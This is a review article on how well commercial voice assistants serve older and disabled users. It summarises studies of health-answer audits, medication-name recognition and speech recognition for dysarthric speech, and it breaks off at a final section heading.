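# Commercial voice assistants for older adults and disabled users: what pilot studies show about performance and health information

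## How a voice assistant answers a health question, and how its performance is measured

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and either answers aloud or carries out an action, such as setting a timer or dimming a lamp. Familiar examples are Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri. They run on phones, watches and smart speakers, which are household loudspeakers with microphones and a built-in assistant, such as the Amazon Echo or Google Home. Most requests are for everyday tasks. Amazon (2026) reports that in Japan, Alexa carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in twelve months and received about 410 million questions.

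Researchers on ageing and disability became interested in voice assistants because speech seems to avoid the obstacles that screens and keyboards present. Failing sight is the clearest example. One older adult interviewed for *Voice Assistants for Health Self-Management* (Mahmood, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found it "more and more laborious" to get through anything visual, in print or on a tablet. Speech can also give people with limited use of their hands more independence. *You have interrupted me again!* (Addlesee and Eshghi, 2024) describes a care-home resident with multiple sclerosis who used Alexa to turn off the bedroom light without calling a carer, and who counted this as the first independence regained since the diagnosis. People with little computer experience already know how to talk, whereas touchscreens require technical knowledge and fine finger control. Mahmood and colleagues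 also cite an experiment in which speech was three times as fast as typing, with a 20% lower error rate, though it used short phone messages, which are an easier test than the names of medicines.

These hopes were reasonable, but the assistants have to be set up on a screen. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* instructs users requesting early access to check their Google Groups settings first, then go through several menus in a phone app. Someone with poor sight and no computer experience will need a relative's help with this.

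### The path of one question

Suppose an older person asks a voice assistant, "Can I take garlic with my blood pressure pills?" A good answer depends on the pills, the form of the garlic and whatever else the person takes. Garlic in food is rarely a problem, but concentrated supplements may lower blood pressure a little and make bleeding more likely.

The device must first detect its wake word, the phrase that makes it start listening, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". A person with a weak voice, common in Parkinson's disease, may fail to trigger it, and a person with memory loss may not recall the phrase. Google and Amazon have relaxed this requirement somewhat. Google lets users adjust how sensitive the device is to "Hey Google" and keep the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer, and Amazon now requires Alexa+ users to say the wake word only once per conversation.

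Next, the device has to detect when the question is over. This step, called endpointing, usually relies on the length of a pause, which is a poor clue. Addlesee and Eshghi point out that in conversation between people, pauses within a speaker's turn last longer on average than the gaps between speakers. People with dementia pause even longer, and more often. Someone who says "Can I take garlic with my" and then searches for the words may therefore hear the assistant already replying about garlic. A longer timeout would help, but it would slow every exchange for all users.

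Addlesee and Eshghi compared two ways of recovering from such an interruption: letting a language model guess the missing end of the sentence, or having the assistant ask for it ("With your what?"). Asking worked better. It is also preferable for questions about medicines, because a plausible but wrong guess ("my dinner") leads to a confident answer to the wrong question. Only the larger models produced good clarifying questions, and only after being given human examples. The researchers tested the models on truncated text, not the recorded speech of people with dementia.

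Speech recognition then turns the sound into words. Companies train their recognisers on huge collections of speech, and the resulting systems work well for the average speaker. They work less well for people who stammer, people whose early hearing loss shaped their pronunciation, and people with dysarthria (unclear speech caused by weak or poorly coordinated speech muscles). The conditions that make hands-free control valuable often affect speech as well.

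How the assistant then processes the words depends on its generation. Older, command-based assistants match each request to one of a fixed set of intents. "Set a timer for ten minutes" fits an intent for timers, with a slot for the duration. The garlic question has no intent of its own, so it goes to a general question-answering function, which looks for a passage to read out. Wording matters a great deal at this stage. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2027) looks back on years of placing assistants in older people's homes and reports that the older adults' fluid, conversational way of speaking caused errors. Some of these participants had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia. Their care partners tended to take over using the device instead of continuing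 to teach them the commands.

A language-model assistant passes the user's words to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce fitting continuations, which composes the reply. It needs no template, so a rambling question can work as well as a crisp one. It also uses earlier turns of the conversation, so a person who has just heard about garlic can ask, "And what about the capsules?" Mahmood and colleagues note that command-based assistants treat each query as a standalone event, so they would not connect the capsules to garlic.

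Neither kind of assistant starts with a list of the user's prescriptions. According to Mahmood and colleagues, 80% of older adults have two or more chronic conditions, so "my blood pressure pills" may mean two of the six drugs a person takes, and someone with a failing memory may be unable to name them. In 2024 they found no commercial assistant that used personal health data in its answers. The new Siri can search a user's messages and emails, which might include one from a pharmacy, though Apple's (2026) examples are restaurant recommendations and hotel confirmation numbers.

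Command-based assistants and those built on language models also fail differently when they have no good answer. A participant in a study by Zubatiy and colleagues told a command-based assistant about a 49th wedding anniversary, asked for gift ideas, and got "I don't know how to help with that." A language model nearly always produces an answer, but part of it may be fluent and false, an error researchers call hallucination. A false answer is worse than an annoying refusal because the listener may not notice the error.

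The assistant now speaks its reply, which the user may have trouble hearing. Age-related hearing loss usually affects high frequencies first, making it harder to hear consonants such as *s*, *f* and *t*, which often distinguish one drug name from another. Background noise adds to the difficulty. A screen can help. Addlesee and Eshghi describe live transcription that let people with partial hearing loss follow conversations in noisy places. A slower voice may also help. Apple lets users set the pace of Siri's speech, but only on devices recent enough to run its most advanced on-device model.

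The person then has to remember the answer, because they can't reread it as they could a leaflet. A listener with a poor short-term memory may keep the opening ("Garlic is generally safe") and lose the exception that followed. They can always ask again, and carers in one project that Addlesee and Eshghi cite were glad of an assistant that would recite the weather forecast 15 times in a row. But a language-model assistant may word its answer differently each time, which is little help to someone trying to check what they heard.

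### What Amazon, Google and Apple ship in late 2026

All three companies have moved to language-model assistants, though many of their customers have not.

Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, runs on models from Amazon and Anthropic, according to PPC Land's *Amazon makes its AI assistant free for Prime members in subscription gambit*. In the United States, Amazon includes it in Prime membership and charges everyone else $19.99 a month, with a free tier for chatting on the website or in the app (Amazon, 2026). Canada also has the full release. In eleven other countries, including Britain, Germany, India and (since 29 October) Japan, Amazon offers early access, which is free for now to customers who buy a new eligible device or request an invitation.

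Gemini for Home is Google's replacement for Google Assistant on speakers and displays. As of August 2026, it was in early access in 20 countries, and households had to opt in. Basic functions, including general questions, are free, but open-ended conversation in Gemini Live mode requires a subscription. Opting in switches the whole home, and Google does not let a household switch back. An older person who has spent a year learning the old commands may therefore lose Google Assistant because a grandchild accepted the upgrade.

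Apple released Siri AI, its rebuilt Siri, on 14 September with the new iPhone software. Apple used Google's Gemini models in training it (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). In November, Apple still labelled it a beta and limited its daily use. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and TechRepublic's *Siri AI Supported Devices* quotes an analyst's estimate that more than half of iPhones cannot run the software behind it. It is unavailable in China. In the European Union it works on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads, a restriction Apple blames on EU competition law (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026).

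Apple is furthest behind on the kitchen speaker, the device that matters most here. Apple's *HomePod mini* product page advertises Siri AI on the new model with the note "Coming in a future software update." On 13 November, Apple began selling HomeView, a home display with a 7-inch screen and Siri AI. It starts at $299, and Apple does not sell it in the EU, according to The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026).

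An older person's assistant may therefore belong to either generation, depending on the country, the age of the phone and whether anyone in the household pressed "Get started". Most published studies tested the command-based generation.

### Four measures

Word error rate describes the recogniser alone. Researchers compare its transcript with what the speaker said, count the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

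WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the recogniser transcribes the nine-word garlic question as "Can I take the garlic with blood pressure bills". It has inserted "the", dropped "my" and replaced "pills" with "bills". Three errors in nine words give a word error rate of 33%. Despite this high rate, most people could still tell what the speaker wanted, and a language model probably could too.

A longer version of the question might be, "My doctor has just put me on hydralazine and I would like to know if I can still take garlic." Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while the similar-sounding hydroxyzine is an antihistamine prescribed for itching and anxiety. If the recogniser writes hydroxyzine and gets the other nineteen words right, the word error rate is 5%, an excellent score, but the person receives advice about a drug they do not take. The formula gives "the" and "hydralazine" equal weight.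 Medicine names are also rarer in everyday speech than the words around them, so the recogniser has been trained on fewer examples of the word that determines the answer.

Task success is the share of attempts in which the user got the intended result. Of the four measures, it is the closest to what people care about and the hardest to define. Success is obvious for a timer. For the garlic question, it should mean that the person came away with correct advice, but a study may count any reply on the topic. The result also depends on how a study counts repair, which is what a user does after a failed request: repeating it, rewording it, speaking louder or giving up. A person who succeeds on the third try has a success rate of 33% if the study counts attempts, but 100% if it counts tasks.

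Answer rate and conditional accuracy need to be read together. Answer rate is the share of questions that the assistant understood and answered. Conditional accuracy is how correct those answers are, leaving out unanswered questions. For example, if two assistants are each asked 50 health questions, the first might answer 20 and get 16 right, for an answer rate of 40% and a conditional accuracy of 80%. The second might answer 45 and get 27 right, for an answer rate of 90% and a conditional accuracy of 60%. The first has the higher conditional accuracy, but it gave the user a correct answer to only 32% of the questions, compared with 54% for the second. The second also gave 18 wrong answers, compared with four for the first. No single percentage shows which assistant is better for someone deciding about pills, because that depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

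The device automatically logs how often it is used, but these counts can be a misleading substitute for the other measures. Zubatiy and colleagues first took frequent interaction as a sign of a successful deployment, but came to distrust it because some of their heaviest users were unhappy and the logs were full of repeated failed attempts at the same request. In a smaller study of medication reminders in seven households, about 38% of user interactions arose from such misunderstandings.

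### Pilot studies and the kinds of evidence

Much of the research in this field consists of pilot studies, which are small, early studies of feasibility. Researchers run them to learn whether people will take part, whether the device works in a real home, and what unexpected problems arise. Pilot studies are too small to estimate an effect precisely. When Mahmood and colleagues tried a language-model prototype with five older adults, all five completed the tasks, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 48% to 100%. The result justifies a larger study, but it is a poor basis for telling a clinic what to expect.

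The studies differ in how much of the process of asking and answering a question they cover. In an answer audit, researchers put a fixed list of questions to assistants, usually in their own clear voices, and grade the replies. Speech recognition tests use impaired, ageing or accented speech and mainly check whether the system recognises the words correctly. In observed sessions, participants put health questions to an assistant while a researcher watches. In home deployments, participants use a device at home as they like for weeks or months. Some of these deployments study a dyad, which is an older or disabled person and a care partner studied as a pair. Surveys, interviews and analyses of online reviews collect users' own accounts, including those of people who bought a device without a researcher's help. Trials of language-model assistants are the newest kind of study, and many test a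 prototype that the researchers built rather than a commercial product.

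## What assistants answer when researchers ask the questions

Answer audits are quick and cheap, so researchers have run many. The results are easy to misread because an assistant's score depends heavily on the speaker's voice, the source of the questions and what the graders accept as an answer.

Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *Just ask Siri?*, asked smartphones 80 questions about quitting smoking in their own New Zealand accents, allowing up to three attempts at each. Bérubé, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants’ Responses to Health-Related Questions in Noncommunicable Disease*, played each question in a computer voice at 150 words a minute through loudspeakers about 10 cm from the device. If the assistant failed, the researchers replayed the question, then tried a male computer voice, then asked it themselves. This is a sensible way to test the answers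 separately from the speech recognition, but few homes offer such good conditions.

Most audits take their questions from the "frequently asked" pages of health websites, where the wording is tidy. Bérubé and colleagues took the most care to choose relevant questions. They gathered 607 questions about seven diseases, had two specialists per disease rate how often patients really ask each one, and kept the top ten. They dropped Alzheimer's disease at this stage because the specialists said that carers, not patients, tend to talk to the doctor about it, so the audit has no questions on dementia.

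The choice of prompts can also make the assistants look better than they are. Kocaballi, Quiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts*, began with 80 prompts and cut them to 30, discarding every prompt that no assistant had recognised in a trial run. One discarded prompt was "What do I do if I have serious chest pain?", which was too long. The eight assistants responded appropriately to 41% of the remaining safety-critical prompts.

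Researchers use different criteria to grade answers. Boyd and Wilson graded the website behind each answer, giving top marks to health agencies such as Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In *Voice Assistants and Cancer Screening*, Hong, Folcarelli and colleagues compared each answer's content with official American guidelines and required it to give the correct starting age for screening. Some audits combine several such judgements into one score, which is convenient but creates other problems.

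### Fifty questions about remedies and medicines

The fullest recent audit is about whether natural remedies are safe to take with medicines, a question many older people face. Kaitiaki's *‘Siri, should I take this pill?’* (2026) reports a test that Charon Lessing and three colleagues at Auckland University of Technology ran in 2022, so the assistants were from the command-based generation. The researchers chose ten remedies, including garlic, fish oil and St John's wort, and asked five questions about each. The first four were what the remedy is for, whether it treats a particular condition, whether it is safe for someone with a particular condition, and whether it can be taken with warfarin, a common drug against blood clots. The fifth paired the remedy with another medicine, which for garlic was the blood-pressure pill lisinopril.

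A nurse and a pharmacist independently graded every reply, mainly against the New Zealand Formulary, a reference work on medicines, and then resolved their disagreements.

Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa all failed to recognise the word "warfarin", so the researchers substituted "blood thinners". This let the experiment continue but made the questions easier. Patients see "warfarin" on the box, and "blood thinners" also covers newer drugs with different interactions. With the new wording, Siri answered 48 of the 50 questions (96%), Google Assistant 43 (86%) and Alexa 21 (42%). If the ten warfarin questions count as failures, as they would have been for a patient who used the drug's name, the figures fall to 76%, 68% and 34%.

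Alexa's gaps were mainly in safety information, where they matter most. It answered 15 of the 20 questions about what a remedy is for or might treat, but only 6 of the 30 about whether a remedy was safe with a medicine or a condition. It answered none of the questions about the ten pairings with medicines other than warfarin. Siri answered 28 of the 30 safety questions and Google Assistant 23. Someone who asked Alexa about St John's wort might therefore learn that people take it for depression but not that it interferes with many drugs.

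The audit is also a real case of answer rate and conditional accuracy pulling apart. Each reply could earn six points: one for understanding the question and responding, one for a source without a commercial interest, up to two for the evidence behind the source, and up to two for agreeing with the Formulary. An unanswered question earned nothing. When Alexa did answer, it averaged a respectable 4.9. Over all 50 questions, its average was

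0.42 × 4.9 ≈ 2.1

Siri averaged 5.3 over all 50 questions and Google Assistant 4.8. Dividing by their answer rates gives about 5.5 and 5.6 for the questions they answered. The three assistants thus gave answers of fairly similar quality but differed greatly in how often they answered. Kaitiaki prints Alexa's 4.9 in the same row as Google Assistant's 4.8, so a reader could mistakenly conclude that Alexa was slightly better.

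The score is a poor guide to whether the advice was right, because correctness is worth only two of the six points. A wrong answer from an excellent medical source earns four points, while a right answer from a supplement seller's website with no evidence behind it earns three. So Alexa's 4.9 is not strictly a conditional accuracy, and nobody can work out from it what share of the answers were correct. Kaitiaki describes the scoring method as validated in previous studies, but one study it cites, an audit of vaccine questions, called its own six-point scale exploratory and had not tested its validity.

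### Mishearing and not knowing what to do

An assistant can fail by mishearing a question, or by hearing it correctly but having no useful reply. The earliest audits found many failures of the second kind. In *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health, Interpersonal Violence* (2016), Miner, Milstein and colleagues spoke nine sentences, such as "I want to commit suicide" and "I am having a heart attack", to 68 phones. They recorded whether the assistant recognised the problem, replied respectfully and gave a specific contact, such as a helpline number.

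All the assistants could repeat the sentences word for word, but most failed to respond adequately. Siri and Google Now, the forerunner of Google Assistant, gave a suicide helpline, but neither recognised "I was raped". Microsoft's Cortana gave a sexual assault hotline but only a web search for suicide. None recognised "I am being abused". Samsung's assistant answered "My head hurts" with "It's on your shoulders." Siri offered emergency services for both a heart attack and a sore foot.

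When Kocaballi and colleagues repeated the nine sentences in 2018, they added a reworded version of each. The assistants responded appropriately to 55% of the originals and 38% of the rewordings. Seven of the eight assistants handled "I was raped", but only four handled "Someone raped me". The companies may have fixed the exact sentences that Miner and colleagues published. Whatever the cause, an audit that reuses a well-known list of questions may overstate how well an assistant responds to a person's own words.

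The assistants did even worse with requests for help with addiction. In *Responses to addiction help-seeking from Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant, Cortana, and Bixby*, only Alexa replied directly to "help me quit drugs", and it gave a definition of the word "drug". When asked for help to "quit pot", Siri suggested a nearby marijuana shop.

Assistants can also fail to recognise the words in a question, particularly the names of medicines. In *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019) recorded 46 people saying the names of the 50 drugs that American pharmacies dispense most, and played the recordings to Google Assistant, Siri and Alexa. They checked only whether each assistant recognised the drug, not the quality of its answer. Google Assistant recognised 84% of generic names, Siri 51% and Alexa 46%. Alexa often mistook a short pause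 within a word for a gap between words, so atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, became "a tour of staten".

Two years later, Palanica and Fossat replayed the same recordings for *Medication Name Comprehension of Intelligent Virtual Assistants* (2021). Because the voices were the same, any difference had to come from the companies' software or the newer devices. On generic names, Siri rose to 75% and Alexa to 67%, while Google Assistant barely changed. On brand names, Google Assistant fell from 92% to 86%. The researchers suggest that it may have become too literal, interpreting a slightly mispronounced brand name as the ordinary word it resembles ("singular" for Singulair).

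Updates can therefore make an assistant worse at some things, and an audit's figures go out of date unnoticed. The figures may also not apply in another country. About a year after these fairly good results, all three assistants had trouble with warfarin in Auckland, and it is not clear why.

### When the answer is on the screen

Siri ranks first in the Auckland audit and last in several others. Much of the difference comes from a reply Siri often gave in those years, "I found this on the web", followed by a list of links on the display. A sighted person with a phone can use the links, but the reply gives no answer to someone who cannot see the screen or hold the phone.

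Hong and colleagues counted on-screen and spoken responses separately. In May 2020, five investigators asked their own phones "Should I get screened for…?" about eleven types of cancer. Siri understood every question but spoke no answers. Google Assistant spoke an accurate answer 64% of the time and Cortana 45%. Alexa replied "Hm, I don't know that" to every question. With only eleven cancers, one more correct answer would have moved any of these figures by nine points, but the gap between Siri's on-screen and spoken results is too wide to be due to chance.

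Bérubé and colleagues counted only spoken answers, reasoning that people with disabilities need them. Google Assistant answered 95% of their questions aloud, Alexa 76% and Siri 21%. In *Clinical Advice by Voice Assistants on Postpartum Depression*, which used 14 questions, Alexa answered aloud most often and Siri least.

| Questions | What counted | Alexa | Google Assistant | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
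| Cancer screening | Any response, spoken or on screen | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Cancer screening | Accurate spoken answer | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| Depression after childbirth | Any spoken answer | 79% | 43% | 36% |
| Chronic diseases | Any spoken answer | 76% | 95% | 21% |
| Remedies and medicines (Auckland) | Question understood and answered | 42% | 86% | 96% |

A ranking of the three assistants means little unless we know what the researchers measured. Kaitiaki gives no separate count of the answers that Siri spoke in full, so the 96% reported for Siri may not reflect what a blind person would have heard. In the 2018 vaccine audit, Siri and Google Assistant averaged just over 5 points out of 6 and Alexa just under 1, but the graders gave full marks for accuracy if the linked page held the right answer, even when the assistant had not spoken it. Spoken answers can also be poor. Alexa replied aloud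 to 79% of the questions on depression after childbirth but gave clinically appropriate advice on 29%.

In Boyd and Wilson's study, Google Assistant gave the best or equal-best advice on smoking for 76% of the questions, Siri for 28%, and a typed Google search for 83%. These results also need careful reading because they are rankings, and the best answer to a question may still have been mediocre. The failure rates are more informative, with Siri giving no useful information on 53% of the questions and Google Assistant on 14%.

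An assistant's answers depend on the device as well as the company. Kocaballi and colleagues put twelve prompts about diet, drinking, exercise and smoking to Siri on an iPhone and on a HomePod. Siri gave seven appropriate responses on the phone and none on the speaker. Google Assistant gave eight on a phone and four on a speaker.

A larger comparison had similar results. In *Quality evaluation of digital voice assistants*, Chia, Wong and Yap asked assistants 74 questions about diabetes. Google Assistant gave a relevant response to 93% of them on a phone and 86% on the Nest Mini, Google's small speaker, but the speaker's answers were much less detailed. Phone assistants scored between 72% and 75% for overall quality, about the same as a typed Google search, while speakers and other non-phone assistants scored between 49% and 57%. Sulli the Diabetes Guru, an Alexa add-on made for people with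 diabetes, scored lowest of all, with a relevant response to 10 of the 74 questions.

In the command-based generation of voice assistants, devices without a screen gave the least information. This complicates the argument that speech helps people who struggle with screens.

### Where the answers come from

Command-based assistants mostly read out, or linked to, something that a person had published, so the source is a reasonable but imperfect clue to an answer's quality. Bérubé and colleagues classed 74% of Google Assistant's spoken answers as coming from expert sources, such as health agencies, medical charities and journals, compared with 60% for Alexa and 8% for Siri, which relied on Wikipedia and similar sites. But Google Assistant drew on commercial websites for 10 of its 19 answers about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition common among older smokers. Boyd and Wilson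 also found advertisements ahead of the first real result for 28% of the questions they put to Google Assistant.

Companies and health organisations have formed partnerships to try to improve the quality of health information. According to Stanford HAI's *Are Voice Assistants a Reliable Source of Health Information?* (2021), Google has worked with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, since 2015 on the health information in its search results.

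The best-known arrangement is in Britain, where the government announced in July 2019 that Alexa would answer health questions with material from the NHS website. *NHS health information available through Amazon's Alexa* (2019) says this will help "especially the elderly, blind" and people who cannot reach the internet in the usual ways. According to AFP's *'Alexa, my head hurts'* (2019), the health department told reporters that Amazon was getting the material free and that other companies were welcome to sign up.

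The government's contract register, Contracts Finder (2019), lists the agreement with Amazon as starting on 14 December 2018, seven months before it was announced, with a value of £0. It gives an end date of October 2024 but also lists the agreement as open-ended. The department did not publish the contract until October 2019, after a freedom of information request that Privacy International's *Alexa, what is hidden behind your contract with the NHS?* describes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK* reports the campaign group's conclusion that Amazon had promised the NHS only credit when Alexa quotes its content. NHS England said that it was giving Amazon no patient data.

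It is hard to tell how much the arrangement improved Alexa's answers. Bérubé and colleagues suggest it is one reason Alexa did better in their 2021 test than in the 2018 vaccine audit. Palanica and Fossat's recordings show that Alexa also became much better at recognising medical words over roughly the same period, which is a simpler explanation. The government's examples were "how do I treat a migraine?" and questions about the symptoms of flu and chickenpox, each of which concerns a single illness and matches an existing page. No page matches a question about garlic and lisinopril, and Alexa did worst on combinations of that kind in Auckland.

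Naming the NHS as the source helps listeners, who otherwise cannot tell a health service's advice from a vitamin shop's. In the test by Bérubé and colleagues, every answer from Google Assistant had a stated source, while 9% of Alexa's and 40% of Siri's had none. But the researchers took the sources from screens and from the online accounts linked to the speakers, so a source could count as stated even if the listener never heard it.

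### The current assistants

A brief search in December 2026 found no audit in which researchers asked Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri AI health questions aloud. The nearest evidence comes from text chatbots, and it varies widely. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that result from an audit of five popular chatbots. The researchers used the free versions available in February 2025 and worded their prompts to push the chatbots towards misleading answers. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) acknowledges that neutral wording would probably produce fewer errors, but adds that most people use the free versions and do not word their questions carefully.

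Assistants score higher on easier questions. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reports nearly 76% accuracy on everyday health questions. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions*, Yilmaz Bozok, Acar and colleagues (2026) took 40 common questions about breast cancer from Turkish websites and had four surgeons grade the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. On a five-point scale for scientific accuracy, the median was 4.75 for ChatGPT and 4.25 for Gemini.

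None of this transfers directly to a smart speaker, which may mishear the question and gives the user no text to reread. The older audits are little help either, because the assistants differed most clearly between 2016 and 2022 in how often they answered. Language models seldom refuse, so the most important measure is the share of their answers that are wrong. A scoring method like Auckland's would measure this poorly because it can give a wrong answer four points out of six.

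### Whose voice, and whose decision

These audits do not include the people who most need a spoken answer. The speakers are researchers, a computer voice or, in the tests of medicine names, volunteers aged 23 to 57. Alexa would probably have scored lower than its 42% in Auckland with an 80-year-old who speaks faintly and pauses to remember the name of a pill.

The phones may be unrepresentative too. Hong and colleagues warn that years of medical searches on their own phones could have given them better results than an ordinary user would get. Boyd and Wilson, working 250 km apart, frequently got different results for the same question. When they asked for an anti-smoking advertisement, one got a public health campaign and the other a video of the "top 40 scariest" examples. Sossenheimer, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Voice Assistants’ Responses to Questions About the COVID-19 Vaccine*,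 partly avoided this problem by having members of the public put two questions to their own phones, but they did not select participants for age or disability.

Audits also don't show what people would do with the answers. "Hm, I don't know that" scores zero, but a person who hears it may call a pharmacist. An accurate reply can also leave out the most useful advice. Healio's *Voice assistants should offer users more thorough information on CRC screening* (2022) describes an audit on bowel cancer in which Siri and Google Assistant gave appropriate advice every time, but no assistant told the user to see a doctor. Bickmore and colleagues had lay people ask the questions in 2018 to find out what they would do with the answers.

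## How well assistants understand impaired, ageing and accented speech

The audits mostly used clear voices. Other researchers have tested speech recognition, usually by playing recordings of impaired speech to a recogniser and counting the errors. When dysarthria is severe, recognisers still get about half the words wrong, or more. But when researchers watched disabled people use a device in person, pronunciation caused few of the failures. Most happened because people worded a command in a way the device did not support, or spoke at the wrong moment.

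### Recordings of dysarthric speech

In *Hey Siri, do you understand me?*, Ballati, Corno and De Russis (2018) played 17 clips of dysarthric speech to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa. The clips came from TORGO, a public database of recordings from eight people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease). Seven of these speakers appear in the clips, and 13 of the clips are the single word "play" or "start". The researchers kept only clips that a human listener could understand perfectly. All three assistants had already understood the same phrases from people without a speech impairment.

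Siri correctly transcribed 8 of the 17 clips of people with dysarthria (47%), and Google Assistant transcribed 10 (59%). Alexa does not show a transcript, but it responded suitably to 7 (41%). Siri's accuracy varied widely between speakers. It correctly transcribed 8 of the 9 clips from four speakers and none of the 8 clips from the other three.

The average word error rates are also misleading. Google Assistant averaged 15% and Siri 69%, but Google's figure leaves out four clips for which it produced no transcript. Counting each of those as 100% wrong raises its average to 35%. The grading of replies was lenient too. When one man said "Some hotels are available nearby", Siri transcribed it as "resume route girl or a rare burger nearby" and offered him what it had found nearby, which was graded as an appropriate response. Alexa told him it was still learning about bird questions, and that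 reply received no credit.

The same researchers then recorded patients at a hospital in Turin for *Assessing Virtual Assistant Capabilities with Italian Dysarthric Speech* (2018). Google Assistant had a word error rate of about 25%. Google Assistant and Siri each gave coherent answers about 60% of the time.

Results were much worse in a study that did not filter for clear clips. De Russis and Corno (2019), in *On the Impact of Dysarthric Speech on Contemporary ASR Cloud Platforms*, sent full sentences from all eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria to the speech recognition services that Google, Microsoft and IBM sell to other companies. For the five speakers with "severely distorted" speech, word error rates were between 78% and 89%, and the best service transcribed two of their 165 sentences without error. The other three speakers had dysarthria so mild that TORGO lists their intelligibility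 as having "no abnormalities", yet their error rates were 15% to 23%, compared with 4% to 7% for people without dysarthria.

A recogniser produces a list of possible transcripts and returns the one it scores highest. De Russis and Corno found that choosing the best transcript on Google's list would have cut the word error rate from 16% to 5% for the three speakers with the mildest impairments. They could identify the best transcript only because they knew what the speaker had said. But an assistant with some information about the user might sometimes be able to choose a better transcript. For example, if it had a record that the user took hydralazine, it could choose that word over hydroxyzine.

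Eight speakers are too few to show how recognition declines as speech gets worse. In *Validity of Off-the-Shelf Automatic Speech Recognition for Assessing Speech Intelligibility*, Gutz and colleagues (2022) studied 52 people with ALS and 20 healthy speakers to find out whether Google's recogniser could grade a patient's speech in place of a clinician. According to a review by Mills, Duffy and colleagues (2025), *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, the recogniser got 82% of words right when intelligibility was normal, 77% when impairment was mild, 49% when moderate, 24% when severe and 3.9% when profound.

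Gutz and colleagues concluded that the recogniser was a poor clinical instrument, partly because it barely distinguished mild impairment from none. This is an advantage for people who just want to use an assistant, since mild impairment made recognition only about five points worse. Recognition dropped steeply between mild and moderate impairment. Because ALS is progressive, people who come to rely on a smart speaker as their hands weaken may later be unable to use it as their speech weakens too. However, the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as their speech declined. It also found that human and machine recognition were not strongly correlated, so families cannot safely judge from how well they understand someone whether a device will recognise that person's speech.

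### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

Recognisers have improved a lot since then, mainly for people with milder impairments. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight services on recordings of the same eight TORGO speakers. For the two speakers with the mildest dysarthria, the leading services had word error rates of about 1% to 2%, as low as for typical speech. For the four with the most severe dysarthria, every service had a rate above 51%.

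Four of the eight services were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, language models that accept sound directly. For severe dysarthria they did no better than ordinary recognisers, presumably because too few words were clear for the models to work out the rest from context. OpenAI's models also sometimes transcribed severely impaired English as another language. An instruction to transcribe word for word largely stopped this and reduced GPT-4o's error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, but it gave no consistent benefit with Gemini.

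OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so these figures may be too pessimistic. They may also be too optimistic, because the speakers wore a microphone on the head, whereas a smart speaker may be across the room. Some of the companies may also have trained their models on TORGO, which has been public for years.

A bigger and more relevant test for older people comes from the Speech Accessibility Project, a University of Illinois project that collects impaired speech for training recognisers. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people. About three-quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, which often makes the voice quiet, flat and breathy. The rest came from people with ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. The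 largest comparable English collection before this had 22 hours from 16 speakers.

The organisers tested the entries on people whose voices were not in the training data, so the results show how well a recogniser might work for a new user without individual training. OpenAI's Whisper, an open recogniser, had a word error rate of 17.8% as released. The winning team got 8.1% by tuning an Nvidia recogniser on the project's recordings, so the amount of suitable training data seems to matter a lot. The next version of Whisper had a higher error rate, 22.8%, so a newer release is not necessarily better.

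| Test | Speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| De Russis and Corno, three services | Three mildest in TORGO | 15–23% |
| De Russis and Corno, three services | Five most severe in TORGO | 78–89% |
| Alsayegh and Masood, eight services | Two mildest in TORGO | About 1–2% for the leaders |
| Alsayegh and Masood, eight services | Four most severe in TORGO | Over 51% for all |
| Zheng and colleagues, Whisper as released | Mostly Parkinson's disease | 17.8% |
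| Zheng and colleagues, winning entry | Mostly Parkinson's disease | 8.1% |

An average error rate of 8% still leaves some people badly served. Among speakers with Parkinson's, the winning entry's error rate averaged 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so a few had far higher rates. The scoring was also slightly generous, because where a speaker had stumbled or corrected themselves, the organisers compared the transcript with versions of the sentence with and without the stumbles and used the better score. That is reasonable for a voice assistant, which needs only the intended words. But the competitors were tuning open models, not the recognisers inside Alexa or Siri, so smart speaker owners cannot count on an 8% error rate.

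Zheng and colleagues also scored how well each transcript kept the speaker's meaning. In their example, one system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise", which has only one error in five words but changes the question. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which has two errors but would get the right answer from almost any assistant. Across whole systems, however, meaning scores and word error rates agreed closely, and Alsayegh and Masood found the same. Word error rate is therefore a reasonable way to compare recognisers, even if it is a poor way to judge a single request.

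### Recognisers trained for one person or a few words

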